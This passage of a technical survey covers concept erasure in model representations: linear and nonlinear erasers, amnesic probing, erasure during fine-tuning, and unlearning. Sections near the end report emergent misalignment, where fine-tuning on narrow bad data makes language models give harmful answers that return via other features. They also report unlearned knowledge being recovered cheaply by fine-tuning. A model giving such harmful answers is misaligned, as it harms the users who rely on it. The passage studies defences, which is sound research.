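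Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had noticed that a classifier could fail to detect gender across a whole data set but still detect it among, say, nurses. To address this, they trained each INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. He and colleagues proved that if a binary task and concept are associated, no representation with a linear signal about the task can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each task class.

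The proposed method, TC-LEACE, instead guards S within each task class. It applies LEACE to the covariance between Z and S within each class, which removes at most two directions. It requires labels for both Y and S during fitting but not when it is applied. S remains predictable to the extent that Y predicts it, so the method suits cases where the recipient is entitled to know Y.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. The table gives AUROC for representations from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on X-rays.

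| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made linear detection of collapsed lungs much worse, and collapsed lungs became harder to detect in patients who already had a tube than in untreated patients. TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of the loss, with similar leakage within each diagnosis. Its guarantee held only approximately on new patients, partly because it had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung.

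TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depends on a strong association between the two attributes. Across the 85 pairs of celebrity attributes, most of which were only weakly associated, TC-LEACE did not reduce the loss of accuracy by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple tests. For the most weakly associated pairs, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one.

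Subtracting a prediction based on S, as Oracle LEACE does, made leakage worse on the X-rays. Other researchers had proposed this operation for protecting medical images, but He and colleagues found that it raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure. Unlike a map that uses only Z, this one takes the true value of S as an input, so it can add information about S to the representation even while making the overall class means equal.

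## Removing a concept from the reach of nonlinear classifiers

LEACE makes the class means equal, but small neural networks still detected the erased attributes in photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of almost 0.9. Stopping such classifiers requires removing all dependence between the representation and the concept S. Below, X is the original representation from a pretrained model, and Z is the erased one.

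### Linear erasure in a kernel space

One approach turns the nonlinear problem into a linear one by mapping x to a longer feature vector Φ(x), since a linear classifier of Φ(x) is a nonlinear classifier of x. A kernel κ(x, x′) is a similarity score that equals the dot product Φ(x)·Φ(x′). For a polynomial kernel, Φ(x) contains squares and products of the coordinates of x. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ²), Φ(x) has infinitely many features.

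*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applies the R-LACE game to the feature space of Φ. A projection removes one direction of Φ(x), and a linear classifier tries to predict S from the rest. The exact calculation grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, so the paper approximates Φ with 1,024 features. kSAL, which Shun Shao and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the feature directions that covary most with S.

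These methods stop only classifiers that are linear in the chosen features. In the earlier example, z is −1 or 1 when S = 0, and −3 or 3 when S = 1. With features (z, z²), the class means are (0, 1) and (0, 9), so linear erasure replaces the second feature with its average and outputs (z, 5). The class means are now equal, but an adversary can still recover S every time by squaring z. More generally, Akbari and colleagues point out that kernel erasure would guarantee independence only if the feature vectors were approximately normal.

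The erased features must also be mapped back to the original space before other layers can use them, but an exact match may not exist. In the example, no value of z has the features (1, 5), because 1² isn't 5. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a network to output a vector whose features are as close as possible to the erased ones.

In a test on GloVe word vectors, every kernel classifier predicted gender with over 99% accuracy before erasure. The table shows how accurately new classifiers recovered gender afterwards.

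| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel | Polynomial kernel with other settings | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 97% |

Changing the settings of the polynomial kernel was enough to let a classifier recover the concept, and combining several kernels didn't help. Removing the concept did little damage to the word vectors. The correlation between their similarities and human judgments of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396.

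### Calculating dependence instead of training an adversary

Kernel erasure computes the features before erasing the concept. A stronger test recomputes them from the output Z, as an adversary would. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, provides such a test without training a classifier.

Suppose an adversary looks for a function f of Z and a function g of S with the greatest possible covariance. Both functions must have norm 1 in their kernel's space, which keeps them smooth. Without this limit, the adversary could always find a complicated function that fits accidents of the sample. If Φ and Ψ are the feature maps for Z and S, the best covariance equals the largest singular value of

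C = E[(Ψ(S) − E[Ψ(S)])(Φ(Z) − E[Φ(Z)])ᵀ].

HSIC adds the squares of all the singular values σᵢ of C, so it counts every pattern of dependence and not only the strongest:

HSIC(Z, S) = Σᵢ σᵢ².

With a Gaussian kernel on Z and a kernel on S that distinguishes its values, HSIC is zero exactly when Z and S are independent. The standard estimate from n examples is

(1/n²) tr(KHLH),

where K contains the similarities between all pairs of representations and L those between all pairs of labels. The matrix H, which has 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n elsewhere, subtracts the averages.

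If S is binary and balanced, and L is 1 for matching labels and 0 otherwise, the formula simplifies to

HSIC = (A₀₀ + A₁₁ − 2A₀₁)/8,

where A₀₀ and A₁₁ are the average similarities within the two classes and A₀₁ is the average between them. In the example with z = ±1 or ±3, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 2 gives 0.68, 0.50 and 0.19, so HSIC is 0.10. With the ordinary product zz′ as the kernel it would be zero, because the class means are equal. The expression in brackets is the squared distance between the class means of Φ(Z). HSIC thus extends the condition that LEACE enforces from the coordinates of Z to all the features of the kernel.

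An encoder can reduce HSIC by gradient descent, without a minimax game. However, HSIC doesn't reliably measure how much information remains. Multiplying z by 0.1 leaves the information unchanged but lowers HSIC from 0.10 to 0.0001, because the kernel then gives nearly the same value for every pair of points. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. therefore rescale each vector to a standard length first.

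The estimate also requires a table of n² similarities for a batch of n examples, or about 270 million entries when n is 16,384. Both groups avoid building this table by approximating the kernel with a limited number of random Fourier features. Simai and colleagues compared this approximation with the exact calculation at equal batch sizes and found no consistent difference in quality.

### Obliviator

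Akbari and colleagues built their method, Obliviator, on a nested objective:

min over e, max over f and g, of Cov(f(e(X)), g(S)),

where e is the encoder. They replace the inner search with HSIC and add terms that reward keeping other information:

HSIC(Z, S) − τ₁ HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂ HSIC(Z, Xⁱ) − τ₃ HSIC(Z, Y).

Here Xⁱ is the input to the current round of erasure, Y is the task label, and the weights τ set the importance of each term. An unsupervised version leaves out the last term.

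Each round has two steps:

1. The encoder step trains a new network with one hidden layer on this loss.
2. The realignment step looks for functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with X, Xⁱ and Y but have no covariance with S in the kernel space. This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves directly. The values of the best functions become the input to the next round.

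The method includes the second step, realignment, because HSIC combines many patterns into one number. When its terms conflict, the encoder tends to discard patterns that contribute little to the total, even if they are necessary for the task. Realignment makes patterns unrelated to S easier for the next encoder to preserve. Without realignment, a single encoder lowered the accuracy of both gender and profession predictions, then began to oscillate before it had erased gender.

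Two-layer networks also gave a misleading result when used to probe one of these single encoders. Networks trained on its output predicted gender no better than chance, while a kernel classifier was about 80% accurate. The output still contained information about gender, but in a form that made the networks hard to train. After realignment reduced the number of dimensions, the networks did about as well as the kernel classifier.

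Akbari and colleagues measured task accuracy and leakage after every round, which gives a curve of how much accuracy is lost as the concept is erased. They compared their method with INLP, kSAL, an adversarial method called AdS, and two rate-distortion methods, FaRM (2022) and KRaM. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) introduced KRaM as a kernel version of FaRM. The rate is roughly the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors to a given precision. Both rate-distortion methods train an encoder to spread out examples with the same value of S, so that they no longer form a recognisable group.

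On BERT representations of the biographies and of two sets of tweets, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to about chance, while the best of the other methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator also had higher task accuracy than the other methods at every level of leakage. On GPT-2's representations, FaRM and KRaM lost almost all the information about profession.

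How much erasure reduced accuracy depended on the model. When given profession labels, Obliviator could erase gender from the representations of DeepSeek, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. Akbari and colleagues infer that much of the accuracy lost in erasure comes from how a model encodes gender and profession, not from a necessary link between them in the world.

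### Reconstruction with the concept supplied

Simai and colleagues argue that HSIC suits erasure but is a poor measure of what to keep. Their method, from October 2026, uses a conditional autoencoder, the design behind Fader Networks, with HSIC in place of the discriminator. It minimises

E‖X − d(e(X), S)‖² + λ HSIC(e(X), S),

where the decoder d reconstructs X from the erased representation and the true value of S. The encoder reads only X, so it needs no concept label once training ends. The method uses no task labels.

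The argument for reconstruction starts from the case where Z = e(X) is independent of S:

1. Z depends only on X, so learning S as well as X reveals nothing more about Z. Therefore I(X;Z) = I(X,S;Z).
2. The chain rule splits this into I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S), and the first term is zero by assumption.
3. The remaining term is H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S). Only the second part depends on the encoder, and better reconstruction reduces it.

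If reconstruction is perfect, H(X|Z,S) is zero. Then, by Theorem 1, I(X;Z) = H(X|S), which is the most information about X that any representation independent of S can hold. Suppose also that X is an invertible function of S and a second variable U, which stands for everything else. If U and S are independent, I(X;Z) equals H(U). The method builds on Shaham and colleagues' result about recovering a single hidden variable.

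The theorem describes an ideal solution, and Simai and colleagues note that it does not apply to the solutions training reaches. They also tested for dependence directly by comparing HSIC on new tweets with its values after randomly permuting the race labels. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size. The table shows how many samples had a statistically significant dependence.

| Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
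|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, either task | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Erased, mentions task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Erased, sentiment task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Only one sample in 20 should reach significance by chance. Some dependence on race therefore survived, although detecting it took thousands of examples.

The assumption that U and S are independent is also unrealistic for the biographies if U includes profession, since some professions have far more men than women. Simai and colleagues studied such violations with artificial data in which U had three coordinates and only the first was related to S. As they strengthened this relation, probes of the erased representation stayed near chance on S. The two unrelated coordinates could still be recovered almost perfectly, but the first gradually became harder to recover.

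On the BERT biographies, always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7% accuracy. When the methods had reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, the conditional autoencoder kept about 74% accuracy on profession, while Obliviator kept about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. The conditional autoencoder also did better on the representations of three other language models. On the tweets, it matched the supervised version of Obliviator in one task and beat it at low leakage in the other.

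Nearest-neighbour classifiers recovered more information in one case, predicting race from the erased tweets in the mentions task with 57.3% accuracy, where chance is 50.1%. Gender in the biographies was harder to recover, and other probes predicted it with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy.

### Steering with the same decoder

Decoding Z with a different value of S converts the representation instead of erasing the concept. Theorem 1 is not enough to guarantee exact conversion, because the same code could mean different things for different values of S (the reference ambiguity). Simai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no rearrangement of the values of U preserves its distribution. This assumption can hold for discrete variables whose values all have different probabilities, but it fails for continuous ones because of the percentile swap described earlier.

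They tested conversion by making Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, produce less toxic text. Replacing its final hidden state h with the decoder's output at every word ruined the text, because the reconstruction errors accumulated. They therefore added only the difference between two decoded versions:

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic)],

where β sets the strength. They generated 20 tokens after each of 1,000 prompts. The table compares this with activation addition, which adds a fixed vector, and MiMiC, a linear map that matches the mean and covariance of the non-toxic states. Perplexity measures how unlikely the original model finds the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

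| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Activation addition, mild | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| MiMiC, mild | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Conditional autoencoder, β = 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Activation addition, strong | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| MiMiC, strong | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| Conditional autoencoder, β = 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

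Toxicity fell by more than half at mild strength and by almost 90% at high strength, where the text was much less fluent and strayed further from the prompt. The advantage over the simpler methods was modest. In a similar test on Llama-2-7B, steering towards the other gender removed all 13 original-gender words found in the unsteered continuations, and perplexity rose only from 2.28 to 2.46.

This form of steering erases nothing, because h′ still contains all of h. Even full replacement left traces of the original label. New probes classified prompts as originally toxic or non-toxic with 77.1% accuracy, down from 86.8% before conversion, although predicting from a prompt's topic alone gives 71.4%.

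### Keeping edits close to natural representations

A classifier's gradient shows which change to a representation would most affect its prediction of the concept. Following this gradient can produce a vector unlike any that the model computes from real input, which may damage other information. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, limit the change to directions in which real representations vary. Their method, from July 2026, repeats four steps:

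1. Train a small network to predict S from the current representations. To save time, the method retrains it only every eighth round.
2. For each representation x, find its nearest neighbours among the original representations, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary.
3. Calculate the gradient of the network's prediction with respect to x, and keep only the part along those directions. Give more weight to directions in which the neighbours are more spread out, and scale the result to a unit vector u.
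4. Replace x with x − λ(x·u)u, choosing λ so that x moves at most a fixed fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

For example, if nearby representations vary only along the diagonal (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, 0), the method moves x along the diagonal. The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then a linear map that removes the largest differences between the class covariances.

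Avitan and colleagues erased sycophancy, gender and safety labels from 13 language models, for a total of 39 cases. They limited how much accuracy each method could lose on a second attribute, such as profession. The table shows the results for a limit of three percentage points. IGBP is an older method that moves each point to a neural classifier's decision boundary, and the unconstrained version of MANCE++ follows the full gradient.

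| Method | Cases within the limit | Average leakage above chance (points) | Cases at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 | 18.6 | 5 |
| INLP | 39 | 13.8 | 7 |
| IGBP | 38 | 9.4 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 39 | 4.0 | 13 |
| MANCE++, unconstrained | 30 | 9.8 | 11 |
| MANCE++ | 37 | 0.0 | 32 |

The large gap between the two versions of MANCE++ supports staying close to the data. But the unconstrained version also used one step size for all examples, so the choice of direction may not explain the whole difference.

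The leakage figures are probably too favourable. For each method, Avitan and colleagues reported the round in which the probe's accuracy on the test data came closest to chance, which helps methods with many rounds. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error is about one percentage point, twice the margin they allowed for calling a result "at chance". The paper is also inconsistent about Obliviator, which is within that margin in 13 of the 39 cases in one table and in all 39 in another.

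### Mapping each class to the same distribution

MUtE, which Saillenfest published in September 2026, gives each value of S its own invertible map, chosen so that all classes end up with the same distribution. It uses neither an adversary nor HSIC. Suppose a one-dimensional representation is normal with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 when S = 0, and with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 when S = 1. The maps x + 1 and (x − 3)/2 then make both classes standard normal.

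The same maps convert an example from one class to another. A representation of 5 from the second class becomes 1 after erasure, and inverting the first class's map then turns that 1 into 0. In many dimensions, MUtE handles each class separately, alternating between rotating the data and reshaping each coordinate into a normal distribution.

The method chooses which map to apply to each example based on its value of S. It fits the maps with the true labels, but on new data it uses a classifier's prediction of S. Misclassified examples go through the wrong map, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly where the classes overlap.

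On the BERT biographies, MUtE reduced the accuracy of gender predictions to about chance and kept 70.2% accuracy on profession, compared with 55.4% for FaRM and 51.2% for KRaM. On tweets, it kept 71.0% accuracy, slightly less than FaRM's 73.3% and KRaM's 73.1%. When Saillenfest used MUtE to convert representations of short biographies to the other gender and decoded them into text, 85% of the gendered words matched the new gender, compared with 65% for the better of two linear methods. MUtE also changed much more of the remaining wording.

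### Which method works best?

Three of the four newest methods are claimed to be state of the art, but they were tested in different ways.

| Method | Nonlinear methods it was compared with | Probes for leakage | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviator | AdS, kSAL, FaRM, KRaM | Best of three two-layer networks and seven kernel classifiers | Biographies, two tweet tasks |
| MANCE | IGBP, Obliviator | A small network with 200 training steps | Three concepts in 13 language models, 40 attributes of photographs |
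| MUtE | FaRM, KRaM, TaCo, LEOPARD | Networks from the scikit-learn software library | Word vectors, biographies, tweets, online comments |
| Conditional autoencoder | kSAL, FaRM, KRaM, LEOPARD, Obliviator | Best of three five-layer networks | Biographies, two tweet tasks |

TaCo removes selected directions from a representation. LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), uses projections to match the class distributions.

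The October paper doesn't list MANCE or MUtE among its baselines, and Saillenfest didn't test against Obliviator or MANCE. The methods' scores can't be compared across papers either. Avitan and colleagues used 12,000 examples per data set, while Saillenfest trained on about 256,000 biographies. Simai and colleagues report the best of five runs for every method, whereas Akbari and colleagues report the worst of their runs.

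The best-supported ranking is that the conditional autoencoder preserves more than Obliviator on the biographies, where both were tested with the same probes and the gap on BERT is large, at 13 to 18 points. How the autoencoder compares with MANCE is unknown. MANCE has one practical advantage over Obliviator, since its output has the same number of dimensions as its input and can go straight back into the language model.

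### What perfect erasure costs

Even an ideal method has to lose some information. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, show that if Z is computed from X alone and is independent of S, then

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|S) ≤ H(X|S).

An erased representation can therefore hold at most H(X|S) bits of information about X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once S is known. If erasure is only partial, a representation that keeps u bits about X, with u greater than H(X|S), must contain at least u − H(X|S) bits about S.

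Their simplest example has four equally likely values, x₁ to x₄, where the first two belong to one group and the last two to the other. Mapping x₁ and x₃ to one code and x₂ and x₄ to another hides the group and keeps one of the two bits in X, which is the most that can be kept while hiding the group.

The limit concerns information about X as a whole, so it doesn't say how much of a particular task survives. Suppose X consists of just two bits, the concept S and a task label Y, which agree 80% of the time. Two possible codes both hide S completely:

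| S | Y | Probability | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | a | p (¼ of the time) or q (¾) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | b | r |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | b | p |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | a | q (¾ of the time) or r (¼) |

In both groups, code 1 outputs a and b with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and code 2 outputs p, q and r with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Each code, together with S, determines X, so each keeps H(X|S) = 0.72 bits, the most that perfect erasure allows.

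The two codes differ greatly in how well they predict Y. Code 1 records only whether S and Y differ, so Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given either letter, and a classifier can only guess. With code 2, p always means Y = 0 and r always means Y = 1. The classifier has to guess only when the letter is q, so its accuracy is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6/2 = 70%.

No code that hides S allows Y to be predicted with more than 70% accuracy. A classifier using such a code must predict positives at the same rate in both groups, so it makes errors when the true rates differ, as with label shift in domain adaptation. Here the true rates are 20% and 80%, so the error rates in the two groups add up to at least 60 percentage points, an average of 30. Before erasure, Y could be predicted from X with certainty. If S and Y agreed only 60% of the time, the unavoidable loss in accuracy would be 10 points, and if they were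 unrelated it would be zero.

Code 1 also meets both conditions of Theorem 1: perfect reconstruction from Z and S, and independence. A method can therefore preserve as much total information as possible and still lose all the information the task needs. The erasure function that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues propose would produce code 1, because the function pairs values that have the same probability within their groups. Using task labels, or preferring codes that keep similar inputs together, could favour code 2.

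Akbari and colleagues measured how this loss grows in practice by erasing race from representations of tweets and varying how strongly race and sentiment were associated. The table shows the accuracy of sentiment predictions before erasure and after erasure had reduced the accuracy of race predictions to 55%.

| Share of each sentiment class from its main racial group | Before erasure | After erasure | Loss (points) |
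|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.9 |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 6.0 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 11.3 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 14.6 |

Obliviator had no sentiment labels in this test, so some of the loss may have been avoidable.

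## Isolating and removing information inside language models

Most of the erasure experiments so far took vectors out of a model, edited them and trained probes on them. If the edited vectors are put back into a running model, however, later layers can rebuild the concept.

Most language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In each layer, an attention mechanism adds information from other tokens' vectors to that vector, and a small network called an MLP adds an output computed from the token's own vector.

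Either the MLP or attention can undo an erasure. In the earlier coin-flip example, z is −1 or 1 when S = 0 and −3 or 3 when S = 1, so the class means are equal and LEACE would leave z unchanged. But an MLP with two units that compute max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0) can add them to get |z|, which is 1 when S = 0 and 3 when S = 1. A linear probe on the next layer then predicts S correctly every time. Attention can copy the concept back from other tokens. In "The nurse said she was late", erasing gender from the vector for "nurse" leaves it in the vector for "she", and attention can copy it from there to every later token.

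In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured this recovery of erased information in BERT. They used INLP to remove the part of speech (noun, verb and so on, in 12 classes) from one layer, ran the remaining layers, and trained new probes on each of them. These probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy after erasure in any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after erasure in higher layers. When BERT had to guess a masked word, however, erasure in the second layer lasted through all the later layers, where probes scored 33% to 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class. Elazar and colleagues leave the reason for this difference open.

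### Testing whether a model uses what a probe can read

A probe can detect information in a representation that the model does not use. The last step of a language model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for each word. If the matrix maps some direction to zero, that direction can hold information that a probe can read but that never affects a prediction.

Amnesic probing tests for use by removing a property and measuring how the predictions change. Elazar and colleagues applied it to the final vectors of BERT-base, which have 768 dimensions:

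1. Delete directions with INLP until a linear classifier is within one point of always guessing the commonest class.
2. Pass the edited vectors to the word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.
3. As a control for general damage, delete the same number of random directions from the original vectors.
4. As a control for selectivity, attach the true value of the property to the edited vectors and retrain the prediction layer. If accuracy returns, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

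Before any erasure, word accuracy was 94%. It was that high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after INLP | After random deletion | With the property restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
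| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing gives, yet removing this information made word prediction very slightly better. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer and no longer needed it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure harmed word prediction, although six points are too few to establish much.

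Masking the word makes a more natural test, since BERT then has to predict it from context. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random deletion lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most for grammatical words, from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the". On nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. Where the correct word was a conjunction, a determiner or a punctuation mark, BERT now often predicted a noun or a verb.

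The grammatical-relation result is much weaker than it looks, because deleting 738 of 768 dimensions leaves little information for any prediction, and the random deletion was almost as harmful. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with more precise erasure methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, from the mean of that class to the mean of all the others. The table gives word accuracy after erasure, with the random control in brackets.

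| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties. It could hardly have passed for grammatical relations, because the control deleted 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space, which left nothing. Removing grammatical relations with LEACE lowered accuracy by 7 points, compared with 85 for INLP, and the random control lowered it by less than one. So BERT uses grammatical relations, but far less than the INLP result implied. The size of the effect still depends on the erasure method. Mean projection and LEACE both hide a property from linear classifiers, but their results differ by up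 to 7 points.

The choice of eraser also changes which layer appears to matter. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on each layer of BERT in turn. Erasing part of speech with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while erasing it with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, even though linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

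If later layers can rebuild an erased concept, one remedy is to erase it again at each layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. The method fits an eraser to the first layer's input, runs the edited vectors through that layer, fits the next eraser to the output, and repeats this through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model and then applying them together might not work, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive.

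The experiment removed part-of-speech information from Pythia models and from LLaMA, another family of open language models. Performance is in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The last column shows the performance of a predictor that uses only how common each token is. SAL is an older eraser that also equalises the class means but doesn't correct for correlations between features.

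| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The paper takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. It adds that using SAL alone would have overstated this reliance, because SAL did more damage while removing the same concept.

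LEACE probably also exaggerates how much language models rely on part of speech. After part-of-speech information was scrubbed from Pythia 12B, the model predicted text less well than token frequencies alone would. Losing that information can't explain the result, because a model with no grammatical information could still use token frequencies. Some of the damage must come from giving the layers vectors unlike those they received in training. The random control doesn't rule this out, because although it deletes the same number of dimensions, a random subspace of a large vector probably contains much less of the variation between tokens than the part-of-speech directions do.

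The paper recommends tests on narrower concepts. It also suggests scrubbing during training, but warns that gradient descent might bypass the constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

### Erasing a concept during fine-tuning

In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which uses erasure to control what a model learns. The developer finds directions that represent an unwanted concept, projects them out of the model's internal vectors throughout fine-tuning, and removes the projection afterward. During fine-tuning the loss doesn't depend on those directions, so gradient descent doesn't train the model to write to them. The method doesn't change the training data.

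The main application in language models is to emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) projected a small subspace out of every forward pass during this kind of fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.0%. When a random subspace of the same size was projected out instead, the rate was 27.5%.

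The subspace overlapped with the direction that represents the model's role as an assistant (mean cosine 0.57), so the projection might have worked by disrupting assistant behaviour in general. When the experiment was repeated with the overlap removed, misalignment stayed at 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, against 34.0 for the model fine-tuned without the projection. Adding the subspace to an untouched model made it misaligned, which is further evidence that these directions cause the behaviour.

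Applying the same projection to the weight gradients instead of the activations had no effect, possibly because it only stops the weights from learning to write to the subspace directly. Changes elsewhere in the network can still alter what the existing weights write there.

Blocking chosen features can fail if training continues long enough. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises a model for strengthening a fixed set of internal features during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of training data, this cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the task. The misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, and the paper presents evidence that it had moved to other features or layers. Similarly, when a discriminator's training lags behind the encoder's, the encoder can move information into a form the discriminator doesn't yet detect.

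Stopping fine-tuning early is a simpler remedy that does almost as well in many cases. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that it usually avoided emergent misalignment altogether while keeping over 90% of the task performance. It worked for insecure code but not for medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. Erasure during fine-tuning has the most to offer in cases like medical advice, so they would be the most useful test of it.

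### Removing knowledge from the weights

Erasing a concept from a model's activations leaves the weights that compute it in place, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the eraser. An eraser also usually hides a property of the current input, such as the gender of the person in a biography, whereas unlearning tries to remove knowledge or abilities from the model, such as virology or Spanish, whatever the input is.

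One widely used unlearning method does work through representations. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes the model to minimise

E‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here h is the vector at a chosen layer and h₀ is the same vector in the original model. The first term pushes the vectors for texts on the unwanted subject, x_f, towards a fixed vector with random direction u and length c, which later layers can't use. The second term keeps the vectors for other texts, x_r, close to their values in the original model.

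After a subject is removed from a language model, the model does badly on that subject, but its weights may still contain most of the knowledge. Further training can test for this, much as a new probe can test whether an encoder's output still contains information that its discriminator failed to find. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. They removed biology in several ways, then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as a model with no biology removed.

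| How the model lost biology | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out related subjects too | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge. A model trained without the articles needed about seven times as much further training as the RMU model to reach the same point.

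Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, got a similar result with a different unlearning method in a model with 800 million parameters. The method trains the model to maximise the entropy of its predictions on the unwanted subject, the same goal that Roy and Boddeti gave their encoder. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect.

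### Gradient routing

Selective gradient masking, in the last row of the table, is a form of gradient routing. Gradient routing controls, during training, where a network stores particular information, so that a developer can later delete that part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as an alternative to adversarial training and activation erasure.

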